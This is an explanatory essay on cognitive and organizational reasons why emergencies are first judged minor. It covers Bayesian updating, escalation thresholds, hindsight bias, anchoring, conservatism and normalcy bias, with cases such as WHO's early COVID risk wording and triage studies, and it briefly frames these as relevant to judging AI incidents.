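# Why emergencies are first judged minor: cognitive and organizational mechanisms, and how they bear on AI incidents and capability jumps

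## What a severity judgment is, and when a low one is a mistake

In the first minutes or days of an emergency, someone has to estimate from incomplete evidence how serious it is. A nurse may have to assess a patient arriving at a hospital, a health agency a cluster of pneumonia cases, or a software company an odd log entry. Some of these first estimates turn out far too low, and psychologists, sociologists and accident investigators have proposed several explanations. Some concern individuals, who may keep later estimates too close to a low first one (anchoring) or interpret signs of danger as part of ordinary life (normalcy bias). Others concern groups that settle on a wrong account of events, and organizations in which warnings don't reach senior staff. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to make similar judgments about strange behaviour by their systems and sudden gains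 in what those systems can do.

A low estimate that was reasonable at the time needs none of these explanations. Distinguishing it from a mistaken one requires a little probability theory and a careful choice of cases to study.

### Belief, level and response

A severity judgment is an assessor's belief, at a given moment, about how bad an event is or will become. A severity level is the official category assigned to the event, such as "moderate" or "priority 2", and it determines who is told and what they are supposed to do. The response is what people actually do. Escalation means passing an event to people with more authority or raising its severity level. The judgment, level and response can fail to match, but accounts of disasters often don't distinguish them and use a phrase like "they thought it was minor" for all of them.

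The World Health Organization (WHO) gave the global risk from the new coronavirus as moderate in its published reports of 23, 24 and 25 January 2020. In a footnote to its *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) of 28 January, WHO attributed this to a wording error and said that the assessment behind its actions and its advice to countries had been "high" globally and "very high" in China. The correction did not declare an international health emergency, as The Jakarta Post's *Confusion as WHO corrects China virus global risk level* (2020) pointed out, and on 23 January WHO had stopped short of declaring one. By WHO's account, then, its staff judged the risk to be high during those three days, while its reports called the risk moderate and it had not declared an emergency. If so, a historian who had only the published risk level would wrongly conclude that WHO's staff underrated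 the virus.

### How far evidence should move a belief

Whether a belief is too low depends on the evidence behind it. Bayes' rule gives the strength of belief that the evidence supports, and it is easiest to use with odds.

Suppose that 1 alert in 1,000 at some company proves serious. Before anyone examines a new alert, the odds that it is serious are 1 to 999. The assessor then notices a feature, say a login from a machine that should be switched off, which is 50 times likelier to appear in a serious alert than in a minor one. That factor of 50 is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the event is serious than if it is minor. The rule is a multiplication:

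odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here that gives 1/999 × 50 = 50/999. Odds of 50 to 999 correspond to a probability of 50/1,049, or about 5%.

The figure is low, even with such a telling sign, because minor alerts heavily outnumber serious ones. About 20 of every 21 alerts with this feature are still minor, so an assessor who thinks "probably nothing" is right. If a second feature, independent of the first, also has a likelihood ratio of 50, the odds become 2,500 to 999 and the probability rises to about 71%. An assessor who has seen both features and stops at 10% has under-updated, which means changing a belief by less than the evidence warrants, for whatever reason.

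The reliability of the arithmetic depends on its inputs. A company with years of logs can count how many past alerts proved serious, but nobody can do this for a kind of event with no history. Two careful people may then start from very different odds and end with very different beliefs, even though neither reasoned badly.

### Why a 5% chance can demand action

A belief of 5% does not settle what to do. An assessor can go wrong by treating a serious event as minor, which is a miss, or by treating a minor event as serious, which is a false alarm, and the two seldom cost the same. Write F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. If the event is serious with probability p, escalating costs (1 − p) × F on average and holding back costs p × M. Escalating is the cheaper course when

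p > F / (F + M)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this threshold for programs that classify cases. The best action can therefore be the one that suits the less likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The alert in the example has about a 5% chance of being serious, almost five times the threshold. Not escalating it has an expected harm equal to 4.8 false alarms, compared with just under one for escalating it. An assessor who writes "probably nothing" and files the alert at the lowest level is therefore right about the probability but has chosen the wrong level. Bias need not be the cause, since the company may have told its staff to escalate only what is probably serious. If a miss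 were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 9%, and the same 5% belief would justify the lowest level.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* traces this reasoning in medicine to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer. Clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). When the benefit of treating the sick is nine times the harm of treating the healthy, the threshold for treatment is a 10% probability of disease. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, put such cases to 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians. More of them chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm rose, as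 the rule requires. But a model that added regret and intuition matched their choices better than the pure calculation did, even though the researchers had told them what the calculation recommended. This was a small survey about imaginary patients, so it supports the rule only as a rough description of what physicians do.

Astronomers have written down in advance their thresholds for responding to asteroids. IAWN and SMPAG, its sister group of space agencies, submitted the criteria to a United Nations committee in *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017). The network issues a warning once an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, a figure the paper describes as a compromise between alarmism and warning too late. Preparations on the ground, which cost more than a warning, begin only above 10%, for an object more than 20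 metres across that is due within 20 years.

The scheme was first used for the asteroid 2024 YR4. According to Kofler in *Near Earth Asteroids*, the estimated chance of an impact in 2032 was 1.3% on 29 January 2025, and the United Nations space office notified every member state. The space agencies met and decided that it was too early to plan a mission. The estimate peaked at 3.1% and had fallen to 0.004% by 24 February. The astronomers were right to raise the alarm, even though they believed throughout, also correctly, that the asteroid would probably miss.

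The formula treats events as either serious or minor, but real events vary in degree. It also treats F, the loss from a false alarm, as fixed. People who have heard many false alarms may be less attentive to the next one (alarm fatigue), and F should include that loss. An assessor who escalates every alert like the one in the example will be wrong 20 times in 21, and their superiors will need to understand why.

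### What knowing the outcome does to a judge

People who investigate an emergency already know how it ended, so they can be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in three experiments with students in Israel, published in 1975.

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these four groups were told something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. Those who had not been told the outcome put the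 probability of a British victory at 33.8%, and those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events and six rounds, students who had been told an outcome rated it more probable than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds.

The students also rated how much each fact in the passage mattered, from one to seven. That British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students told that the British had won and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkas had. This may be the most uncomfortable result for anyone investigating a missed warning, because knowing the outcome changed which facts looked like signals.

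Asking people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the probability they gave it was still 9.2 points higher. In the third, students had to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered, much as an inquiry reconstructs what officials must have thought. The probability was 8.7 points higher.

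Fischhoff also raised the objection that learning how an event ended can be real evidence about how such events tend to go, so some upward revision may be sound. But this objection does not apply to the later experiments, in which participants had to estimate the view of someone who lacked that evidence.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. The two failures may be the same study, since both concern depressive symptoms and report their null result in almost the same words. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The bias can also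 sometimes be reduced. In the experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who had first given the true outcome a probability of 58.85% in hindsight lowered it to 49.22% when asked for the view from before the event, a correction about as large as the usual bias. However, many studies using other methods have found the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review that looks back on the 1975 paper, describes the bias as present in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and warnings about it as having no discernible effect. The general tendency looks well supported, but its size in any one inquiry is unknown.

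Outcome bias is a different error. It affects how people grade a decision, and it can arise even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and money gambles to students who understood that they had all the relevant information. The students rated the thinking as better, and the person as more competent, when the result was good. The first of the five studies had only 20 subjects, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and again found the effect.

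Both errors can come up in court cases. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced them to prison for failing to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, interprets the verdict as an example of hindsight bias. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official, according to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015).

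### Why a file of disasters makes every early judgment look biased

Studying only disasters would mislead even a reviewer free of hindsight bias. Suppose an assessor gives each of 1,000 alerts a 5% chance of being serious, and the estimate is exactly right, so 50 of them prove serious. A reviewer who examines only those 50 will find 50 underestimates and no overestimates, because the review leaves out the 950 alerts for which 5% was, if anything, too high.

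Lerch and colleagues showed how badly judging forecasts only after extreme outcomes can mislead. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a perfect forecaster, who knew everything knowable in advance, with an "extremist" who added the same large amount to each perfect forecast. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. By their formula, when the outcome was 3, the perfect forecast averaged only 1. A forecaster judged only after catastrophes therefore does best by always predicting catastrophe.

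The remedy is to group cases by what people predicted. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. Most of the best-selling items will have beaten their forecasts, however good the forecasts were, but all the items with a forecast of ten should average ten sales. For emergencies, this means taking every event that assessors gave a 5% chance of becoming serious and counting how many did.

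Hospitals keep records that allow something close to this. Nurses in most American emergency departments sort arriving patients into five levels, from I (most urgent) to V. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared these levels with the care that patients went on to need in 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals. Nurses rated 28.9% of visits too severe and only 3.3% too mild, although they placed a third of the patients who needed critical treatment at level III or below. A low threshold for escalation would produce this imbalance, but Sax and colleagues also suspect that nurses get less training in estimating the resources a patient will use. Because the study judged ratings by what happened later, some may count as too mild only because the patient declined in a way nobody could have foreseen on arrival. Other low ratings do look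 like real mistakes, such as the level IV ratings given to a few patients with acute strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs.

### When a case shows a mechanism at work

A low early judgment followed by a disaster is therefore weak evidence of bias. A mechanism explains the judgment only if the judgment was lower than the evidence available at the time supported, and wrong in the way that mechanism predicts. Showing that the judgment was too low isn't enough to identify the mechanism, because every mechanism discussed here predicts judgments that are too low.

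Researchers can meet this standard directly in experiments by giving everyone the same facts, varying only the suspected cause, and seeing whether the judgments change. Real emergencies are harder to assess because nobody can state the one correct probability for an event that happens once, as Fischhoff conceded about the Gurka war. For these, the useful evidence is what people wrote before the outcome and how others with the same facts judged the situation. In an organization, the "available" facts have to include what anyone inside it knew. A director can reason soundly from the reports that arrive while an engineer's warning goes unread elsewhere in the organization, in which case the fault lies in how information passes between them.

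| Mechanism | Where it acts | The departure it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring and insufficient adjustment | Starting value | With the same evidence, a lower first number or category leads to a lower judgment |
| Normalcy bias | Reading of signs | Assessors treat signs of a threat as almost as likely on an ordinary day |
| No evidence of harm taken as evidence of no harm | Missing data | Silence reassures people even when harm would not yet have come to light |
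| Breakdown in sensemaking | Shared account | A group holds to an account that the facts contradict, or has no account |
| Filtering of warnings | Passage of information upward | Decision-makers rate the event lower than the people who hold the evidence |

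## Anchoring and insufficient adjustment: how a first estimate holds later ones down

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which they spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number the wheel stopped at, and then asked for the actual percentage. The wheel's number had no bearing on the correct answer, but the median estimate was 25 among people who saw it stop at 10 and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65.

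An anchor is a number or category that someone considers before making a judgment, and anchoring is the pull of the judgment towards it. In an emergency, the anchor might be the first casualty figure on the radio or the severity level a night-shift engineer entered on a form. If people respond to these anchors as participants did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, where a number from a wheel of fortune shifted their estimates, a low first figure will keep later ones too low even after better evidence has arrived.

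### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results, about half of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect (Hedges' g) was 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average person in a high-anchor group above about 80% of a low-anchor group.

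Journals prefer positive results, which can inflate such an average. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias in this literature, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it. An earlier version of their paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction as small. The average is still a poor guide to any one setting, because about 94% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than sampling error.

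The anchoring effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something other than the quantity being estimated, or when participants were exposed to it without comparing anything with it. On anchors of this last kind, the LessWrong discussion *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* cites a 2008 study by Critcher and Gilovich that found an effect and a much larger replication that found none. Effects were also smaller when participants were paid for accuracy or trained against the bias.

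Comparisons between published studies can mislead, since studies that pay participants may differ from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* therefore reports an experiment on 1,968 people that varied the conditions directly, with a preregistered analysis plan. Anchoring was stronger when people had to hold other things in mind and when the anchor was more extreme. It was weaker when the anchor was less informative and among people who thought they knew more about the topic. Payment made little or no difference this time. Even absurd anchors may work. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, expect that asking people whether San Francisco's average temperature exceeds 558 degrees will shift their estimates of it.

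### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too early, a process called insufficient adjustment. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich worked it out in more detail from 2001. In one of their examples, most people don't know the freezing point of vodka, but they know that water freezes at 0°C and that vodka freezes at a lower temperature, so they use 0°C as their own anchor.

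In the model, a person first asks whether the anchor, 0°C, is a plausible freezing point for vodka. It isn't, so they subtract a few degrees and test again, repeating this until a value seems plausible. The bias comes from stopping at the first plausible value. Suppose someone would accept anything between −10°C and −35°C. Coming down from zero, they stop at about −10°C, although the middle of their range is below −20°C. Someone coming up from −60°C would stop at about −35°C.

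Moving in steps takes time, and this makes the model testable. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote the process as a formula:

distance moved from the anchor = size of a step × number of steps completed

A person who adjusts in steps of 5 degrees, each taking two seconds, has moved 10 degrees from the anchor after five seconds and 20 degrees after eight. An interruption at five seconds should therefore leave the estimate closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with a total of 898 people.

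| Task | People | Time allowed | Pull towards the anchor | Stronger with less time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of rivers | 180 | Two minutes in total, or no limit | Large | No |
| Distances between cities, marked on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | Reversed: higher anchors led to lower estimates | No |
| Number of letters in a grid, with two answers to choose from | 60 | One second each, or no limit | None found | No |
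| General knowledge, such as the height of the tallest redwood | 368 | Seven seconds each, or no limit | Large | No |

Only the studies of rivers and general knowledge found the usual anchoring effect, so only they could show whether time pressure strengthens it. In the river study, the time limit cut the median completion time from 266 seconds to 124. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,629 km in the hurried group and 1,507 km in the unhurried group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the general knowledge study, time pressure cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, and the anchoring effect again didn't change reliably. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

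A defender of the model could reply that hurried people may take their steps faster rather than stop earlier, since the model doesn't specify how long a step takes. The experimenters supplied all the anchors, whereas Epley and Gilovich first applied the model to anchors that people supply for themselves, as in the vodka example. Later researchers have dropped that distinction. Participants in some earlier experiments could also report their steps one by one when asked. Röseler and colleagues accept that some kind of adjustment may occur, but they reject the version in which people move steadily in one direction, and suggest that people may go past a value and come back.

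The evidence on mental effort also conflicts. The finding that a distracting task increases anchoring fits the adjustment model, which *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* lists as one of the two models that best match its results. But when a group led by Röseler repeated Epley and Gilovich's experiments in 2022, distraction made no difference.

### Other explanations for the same effect

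Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed selective accessibility, an explanation of anchoring that doesn't rely on stepwise adjustment. In their account, a person asked whether the Volga is longer than 7,000 km considers the possibility that it is. Facts consistent with the river being very long then come to mind more easily and raise the person's estimate. Harris and colleagues in 2019 and Bahník in 2021 looked for this shift in what comes to mind and didn't find it, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified.

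An anchor may instead change how people use a scale without changing their beliefs, an effect Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon called scale distortion. After thinking about a very large number of kilometres, a person may attach a larger number to the same mental picture of a river. In Frederick and Mochon's experiments, the anchor did not affect related judgments on other scales. In an emergency, an official whose estimate of the injured is low only because of a small number heard earlier might still picture the scene accurately and send the right number of ambulances.

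Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018 that stopping early can be rational. Each further adjustment takes time and effort, so a sensible person stops once the expected gain in accuracy is no longer worth it, and accepts some remaining bias in exchange for a quicker answer. In their experiments, people relied more on the anchor when taking longer was penalized more heavily, although Röseler and colleagues think the task was so unlike the usual ones that the result may not be anchoring. If Lieder and colleagues are right, a commander could reasonably stay close to the first figure in the first minute of a fire, but not an hour later, when the stakes easily justify a little more thought.

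The *Metastudy* results also fit noise-based accounts of anchoring, in which an anchor has more influence over people whose idea of the answer is vague. This would help explain why knowledge reduces the effect. It would also mean that a first number matters most in new kinds of emergency, where nobody has a firm idea of the scale.

The evidence for anchoring is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. When experimenters change only the anchor, people's answers change, which shows that the anchor caused the difference. An investigator who attributes a low estimate to "insufficient adjustment" is also making a claim about how the assessor was thinking, which the usual evidence from an emergency can't support.

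### When the first figure carries information

The wheel experiment is convincing because nobody could learn anything about the United Nations from the wheel. But a first damage estimate comes from someone who looked at the damage, so later assessors should give it some weight, and a later estimate close to it may be correct.

Suppose the first report of a flood puts the number of damaged houses at 100, and a separate survey puts it at 400. If the two are equally reliable, the best estimate is the average, 250. An assessor who answers 250 is well below the survey's figure but has made no mistake, while one who answers 150 has given the first report too much weight. If the survey's error variance is only a ninth of the first report's, the survey deserves nine times the weight. The best estimate is then 370, and 250 is much too low. An observer can't tell how much of the first figure's influence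 was a mistake without some idea of how reliable that figure was.

The calculation also assumes that the two figures are independent. A second team that starts from the first team's figure of 100 and reports 130 may have made only a small correction to it. Someone who reads both reports could then become more confident because they agree, even though both figures rest largely on one observation.

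Uninformative anchors move participants less, so people seem to make some allowance for an anchor's reliability. Part of the average effect of 0.825 may therefore be a sensible use of hints. In the river study, for example, participants were correctly told whether the river was longer or shorter than the anchor, and in the general knowledge study the anchor appeared as another participant's answer. So the average doesn't measure how far a real first estimate would mislead people. An informative figure probably has more influence than a random one, but some of that influence is justified.

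Many first assessments are labels rather than numbers, such as "minor gas leak", "viral infection" or "test account". A label gives an assessor a starting point, as a number does, but also suggests what to look for. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, discuss an experiment in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient influenced physicians. They argue that such a suggestion may act through confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that favours an idea they already hold and discount the rest. Nobody had recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand, so the result couldn't separate anchoring from confirmation bias. Martínez and Martínez propose comparing such suggestions with neutral cues, such as telling a doctor that this is the 47th patient of the day.

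### Emergency physicians and the triage note

Röseler and colleagues cite experiments in which uninformative numbers influenced experts' decisions, including judges' sentences and professional valuations of houses. For expert judgment in real emergencies, the best evidence comes from American hospitals for military veterans. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits by patients with congestive heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill quickly.

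Before a physician sees the patient, a nurse records the reason for the visit. All the patients in the study had heart failure, but nurses mentioned it in only 4.1% of visits; in the rest, they recorded a reason such as "shortness of breath". Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same physician with and without a mention of heart failure, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several risk factors for clots.

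| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Physician tests for an embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, when it happens | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Physician orders the usual blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row shows that clots came to light over the following month at about the same rate in both groups. If the nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly in patients who were unlikely to have a clot, that rate would have been lower in those patients, and testing them less often would have been good medicine. Physicians found roughly one in five of the eventual clots during the visit when the note was neutral, but only about one in 15 when it mentioned heart failure.

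This evidence has some gaps. The confidence interval around the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the patients with the label could have had about a fifth less risk. That might justify some reduction in testing, though perhaps not the one-third drop that occurred. Some clots may have formed after the visit. Nurses did not assign the label at random, and they may have known things about the patients that the records omit. Patients who told the nurse they had heart failure may have told the physician the same, in which case the patient's account was the anchor and the note only recorded it. Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they think anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall.

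It is also unclear whether this is anchoring. Physicians who saw the label ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for a clot, and Martínez and Martínez suggest that this kind of lopsided testing is a sign of confirmation bias. The effect on the patient is the same either way, because an early, less alarming category delayed the search for a more dangerous one.

Reviews of diagnostic failures also identify anchoring as a cause, but they are weaker evidence. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* identifies it in 16 of 30 cases, more often than any of the 24 other biases, and usually near the start of the chain of errors. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes a registry study by Lucas and colleagues of patients who were first admitted below intensive care and then moved to a higher level of care within 48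 hours. Anchoring was the most prominent bias in that study too. Both analyses began with cases that had gone wrong, so hindsight could have affected the coding, and neither could show how often the same reasoning led to a correct diagnosis. Martínez and Martínez also point out that specialists in diagnostic error often disagree about which biases a case contains. Ly and colleagues avoided selecting cases that had gone wrong by including every eligible visit, whatever its outcome.

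### Moving too little, with or without an anchor

People can under-update because they anchor on a low early figure or because they misjudge how strong the evidence is. The second mistake can keep a belief too low even when there was no early figure, so under-updating alone does not show that someone anchored.

Ward Edwards studied it in the 1960s under the name "conservatism". In his best-known demonstration, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

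Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and each blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving four red chips to count:

(7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

The coin toss made the starting odds even, so the odds are now 29.6 to 1, a probability of about 97%. People typically answer between 70% and 80%. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which would be correct if the excess of red chips were only 1.3. Someone who gives that answer has therefore used about a third of the evidence. Edwards, *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, republished online in 2013), reports that changes in opinion are orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule requires, but too small.

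Possible explanations are that people start at 50% and adjust too little, that they underestimate how informative each chip is, or that they combine the chips badly. Cautious revision may also serve people better outside the laboratory, where witnesses repeat each other and instruments share faults, so 12 observations seldom provide as much information as 12 independent draws. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that the shortfall did not depend on the starting odds or grow as chips accumulated, but it was smaller when each chip was less informative.

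### Weak signs and strong signs

If people underreact less as evidence gets weaker, they might overreact when it is very weak, but few experiments had used evidence weak enough to test this. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) asked 500 people to judge which of two decks a playing card had come from, and varied how much the card revealed. People revised their judgments about twice as much as they should have after very weak evidence, and too little after strong evidence.

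An earlier version by Augenblick and colleagues includes a formula fitted to these answers. Write S for the strength of the evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. People behaved on average as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

By this formula, a card that should raise a belief from 50% to 51% raises it to about 52%, and one that should raise it to 90% raises it to about 83%. People get it right when the card should raise the belief to 64%.

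Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of news should move their estimate but are unsure how far. They therefore treat it as having something like average strength, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. The pattern also appeared outside the card experiments. Basketball fans overreacted to an early basket in a hypothetical game and underreacted to a late one, which is much stronger evidence of who will win. Prices of sports bets and US stock market options moved too much when the outcome was distant and generally too little just before it.

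This finding does not easily explain why emergencies are first judged minor, because it predicts that people will overreact to weak first signs and under-update only later, when the decisive evidence comes in. But strong evidence can seem weak when it leaves the probability of a serious event low. The odd login in the earlier example of a company's alerts had a likelihood ratio of 50, yet it raised that probability only from 0.1% to about 5%. Under the formula, people would treat the ratio as about 12 and end with a belief of 1.2%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, escalation is worthwhile above about 2%, so they would fail to escalate when they should.

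That calculation applies the formula outside the range of the experiments, in which the starting probability was never below a quarter. People also tend to neglect how rare an event is, which pushes their estimates up. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people notice the evidence and can tell which way it points, but an engineer may ignore a strange log entry or not know whether it is a good or a bad sign.

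Rarity also makes signs harder to combine. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (2026), Piccione and Rubinstein asked students how likely a newborn is to have a genetic trait after testing positive on two tests, A and B. Very few newborns have the trait. Of the babies who test positive on A, 70% have it, and of those who test positive on B, 20% do. The tests are independent both among babies with the trait and among babies without it.

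If 1% of babies have the trait, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and the answer is 98.3%. A positive result on test A alone raises the odds to 7 to 3, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3 × 99 = 231. A positive result on test B alone raises them only to 1 to 4, but because they started so low, its ratio is still 1/4 × 99 = 24.75. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 57.75 to 1, or 98.3%. Among 281 students who answered this question or one of two variants, no more than 3% in any group came close to the right answer. About four in five gave a figure no higher than the larger of the two percentages, and many took the average.

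The students weren't paid for accuracy, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't offer their percentages as estimates for people in general. Still, people in a control room could plausibly make the same error. For example, one team has a sign that makes a rare disaster 20% likely, another has a separate sign that makes it 70% likely, and the meeting settles on 45%. The correct figure depends heavily on whether the signs are independent. If the same faulty sensor produced both, the second adds nothing to the first.

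Other experiments make it harder to predict which way a given assessor will err. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) shows that people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to weak and strong evidence alike. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants given the same information for two tasks underreacted when judging the present state and overreacted when revising forecasts. A severity judgment can involve both tasks, so someone could underrate how far a fire has spread and still overreact to the latest report when predicting where it will go. In an experiment by Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025), people who overestimated the accuracy of their own beliefs changed them less.

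### What a series of revisions can reveal

In an experiment with bags of chips, the experimenter can calculate the right answer and compare it with people's estimates. Nobody can do this in an emergency, but a record of successive estimates can also reveal under-updating. The economist William Nordhaus set out this test for economic forecasts in 1987, and it applies equally to estimates of damage or of AI progress.

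A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict their own next revision. If they expect to raise the estimate tomorrow, they already have a reason to raise it today. Their revisions should therefore average out to zero over many events, and a rise should not make another rise more likely.

Suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being serious, and an inspection tomorrow will justify raising the estimate to 20% in a quarter of such cases and lowering it to zero in the rest. The average estimate after the inspection should still be 5%. An assessor who moves only halfway will put the chance at 12.5% after a bad inspection and 2.5% after a good one. When the full truth comes out, 20% of the alerts put at 12.5% prove serious, so the next revisions in that group average 7.5 points upward. None of the alerts put at 2.5% prove serious, so the revisions in that group average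 2.5 points downward. Because the second group is three times as large, the average revision over all the alerts is zero. The under-updating shows only in the tendency of rises to follow rises and falls to follow falls.

If, by contrast, assessors put every such alert at 1% when the evidence supports 5%, later revisions will average 4 percentage points upward across all the alerts, including those that prove minor. An upward average over a large and complete set of events is therefore good evidence that the early estimates were too low, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be a low anchor or exponential growth bias, the habit of projecting a process that keeps doubling as if it grew in a straight line.

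Augenblick and colleagues used a related test on the betting and options markets. It compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the square of each change in the probability p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p). In the example, the correct estimates move by 0.0075 on average, and uncertainty falls from 0.0475 to 0.04, which is also 0.0075. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, movement and the fall in uncertainty are always equal on average. Less movement than that indicates underreaction, and more indicates overreaction. Researchers can use the test without knowing the correct probability on any occasion, but they need many series of estimates.

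A single series of rising estimates is weak evidence that a forecaster adjusted too slowly. Suppose that in the example a second inspection settles the matter. One alert in 20 will then go from 5% to 20% to 100%, even if the forecaster is perfect. A reviewer who looks only at disasters will see that sequence every time and could easily mistake it for reluctance to face the facts. The estimated chance of an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 also climbed before it collapsed. Counts of confirmed deaths are no evidence of slow adjustment, since they almost always rise while rescuers are still searching. Only repeated forecasts of the final toll, made as the search goes on, can show whether the forecaster was moving too slowly.

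## Normalcy bias: reading the signs of a threat as ordinary events

Normalcy bias is the tendency to read signs of a threat as part of ordinary life, and so to underrate its probability or the disruption it will bring. It can occur even when people have no low first figure to anchor their estimates. *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988), a summary of about three decades of disaster research, notes that people may take a distant explosion for a truck backfiring, or the first tremor of an earthquake for heavy traffic. Normalcy bias needs no history of earlier anomalies, unlike normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually accepts anomalies that its own rules once treated as warnings.

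### Where the term comes from

The term was in use by 1973, when McLuckie's *The Warning System*, a report for the US National Weather Service, defined the bias as "the tendency of people to err on the side of normalcy". On this view, people assume that all is well until whoever issues a warning proves otherwise. McLuckie quoted Charles Fritz, another disaster researcher, who had already noticed that people seize on any vagueness in a warning that allows an optimistic interpretation.

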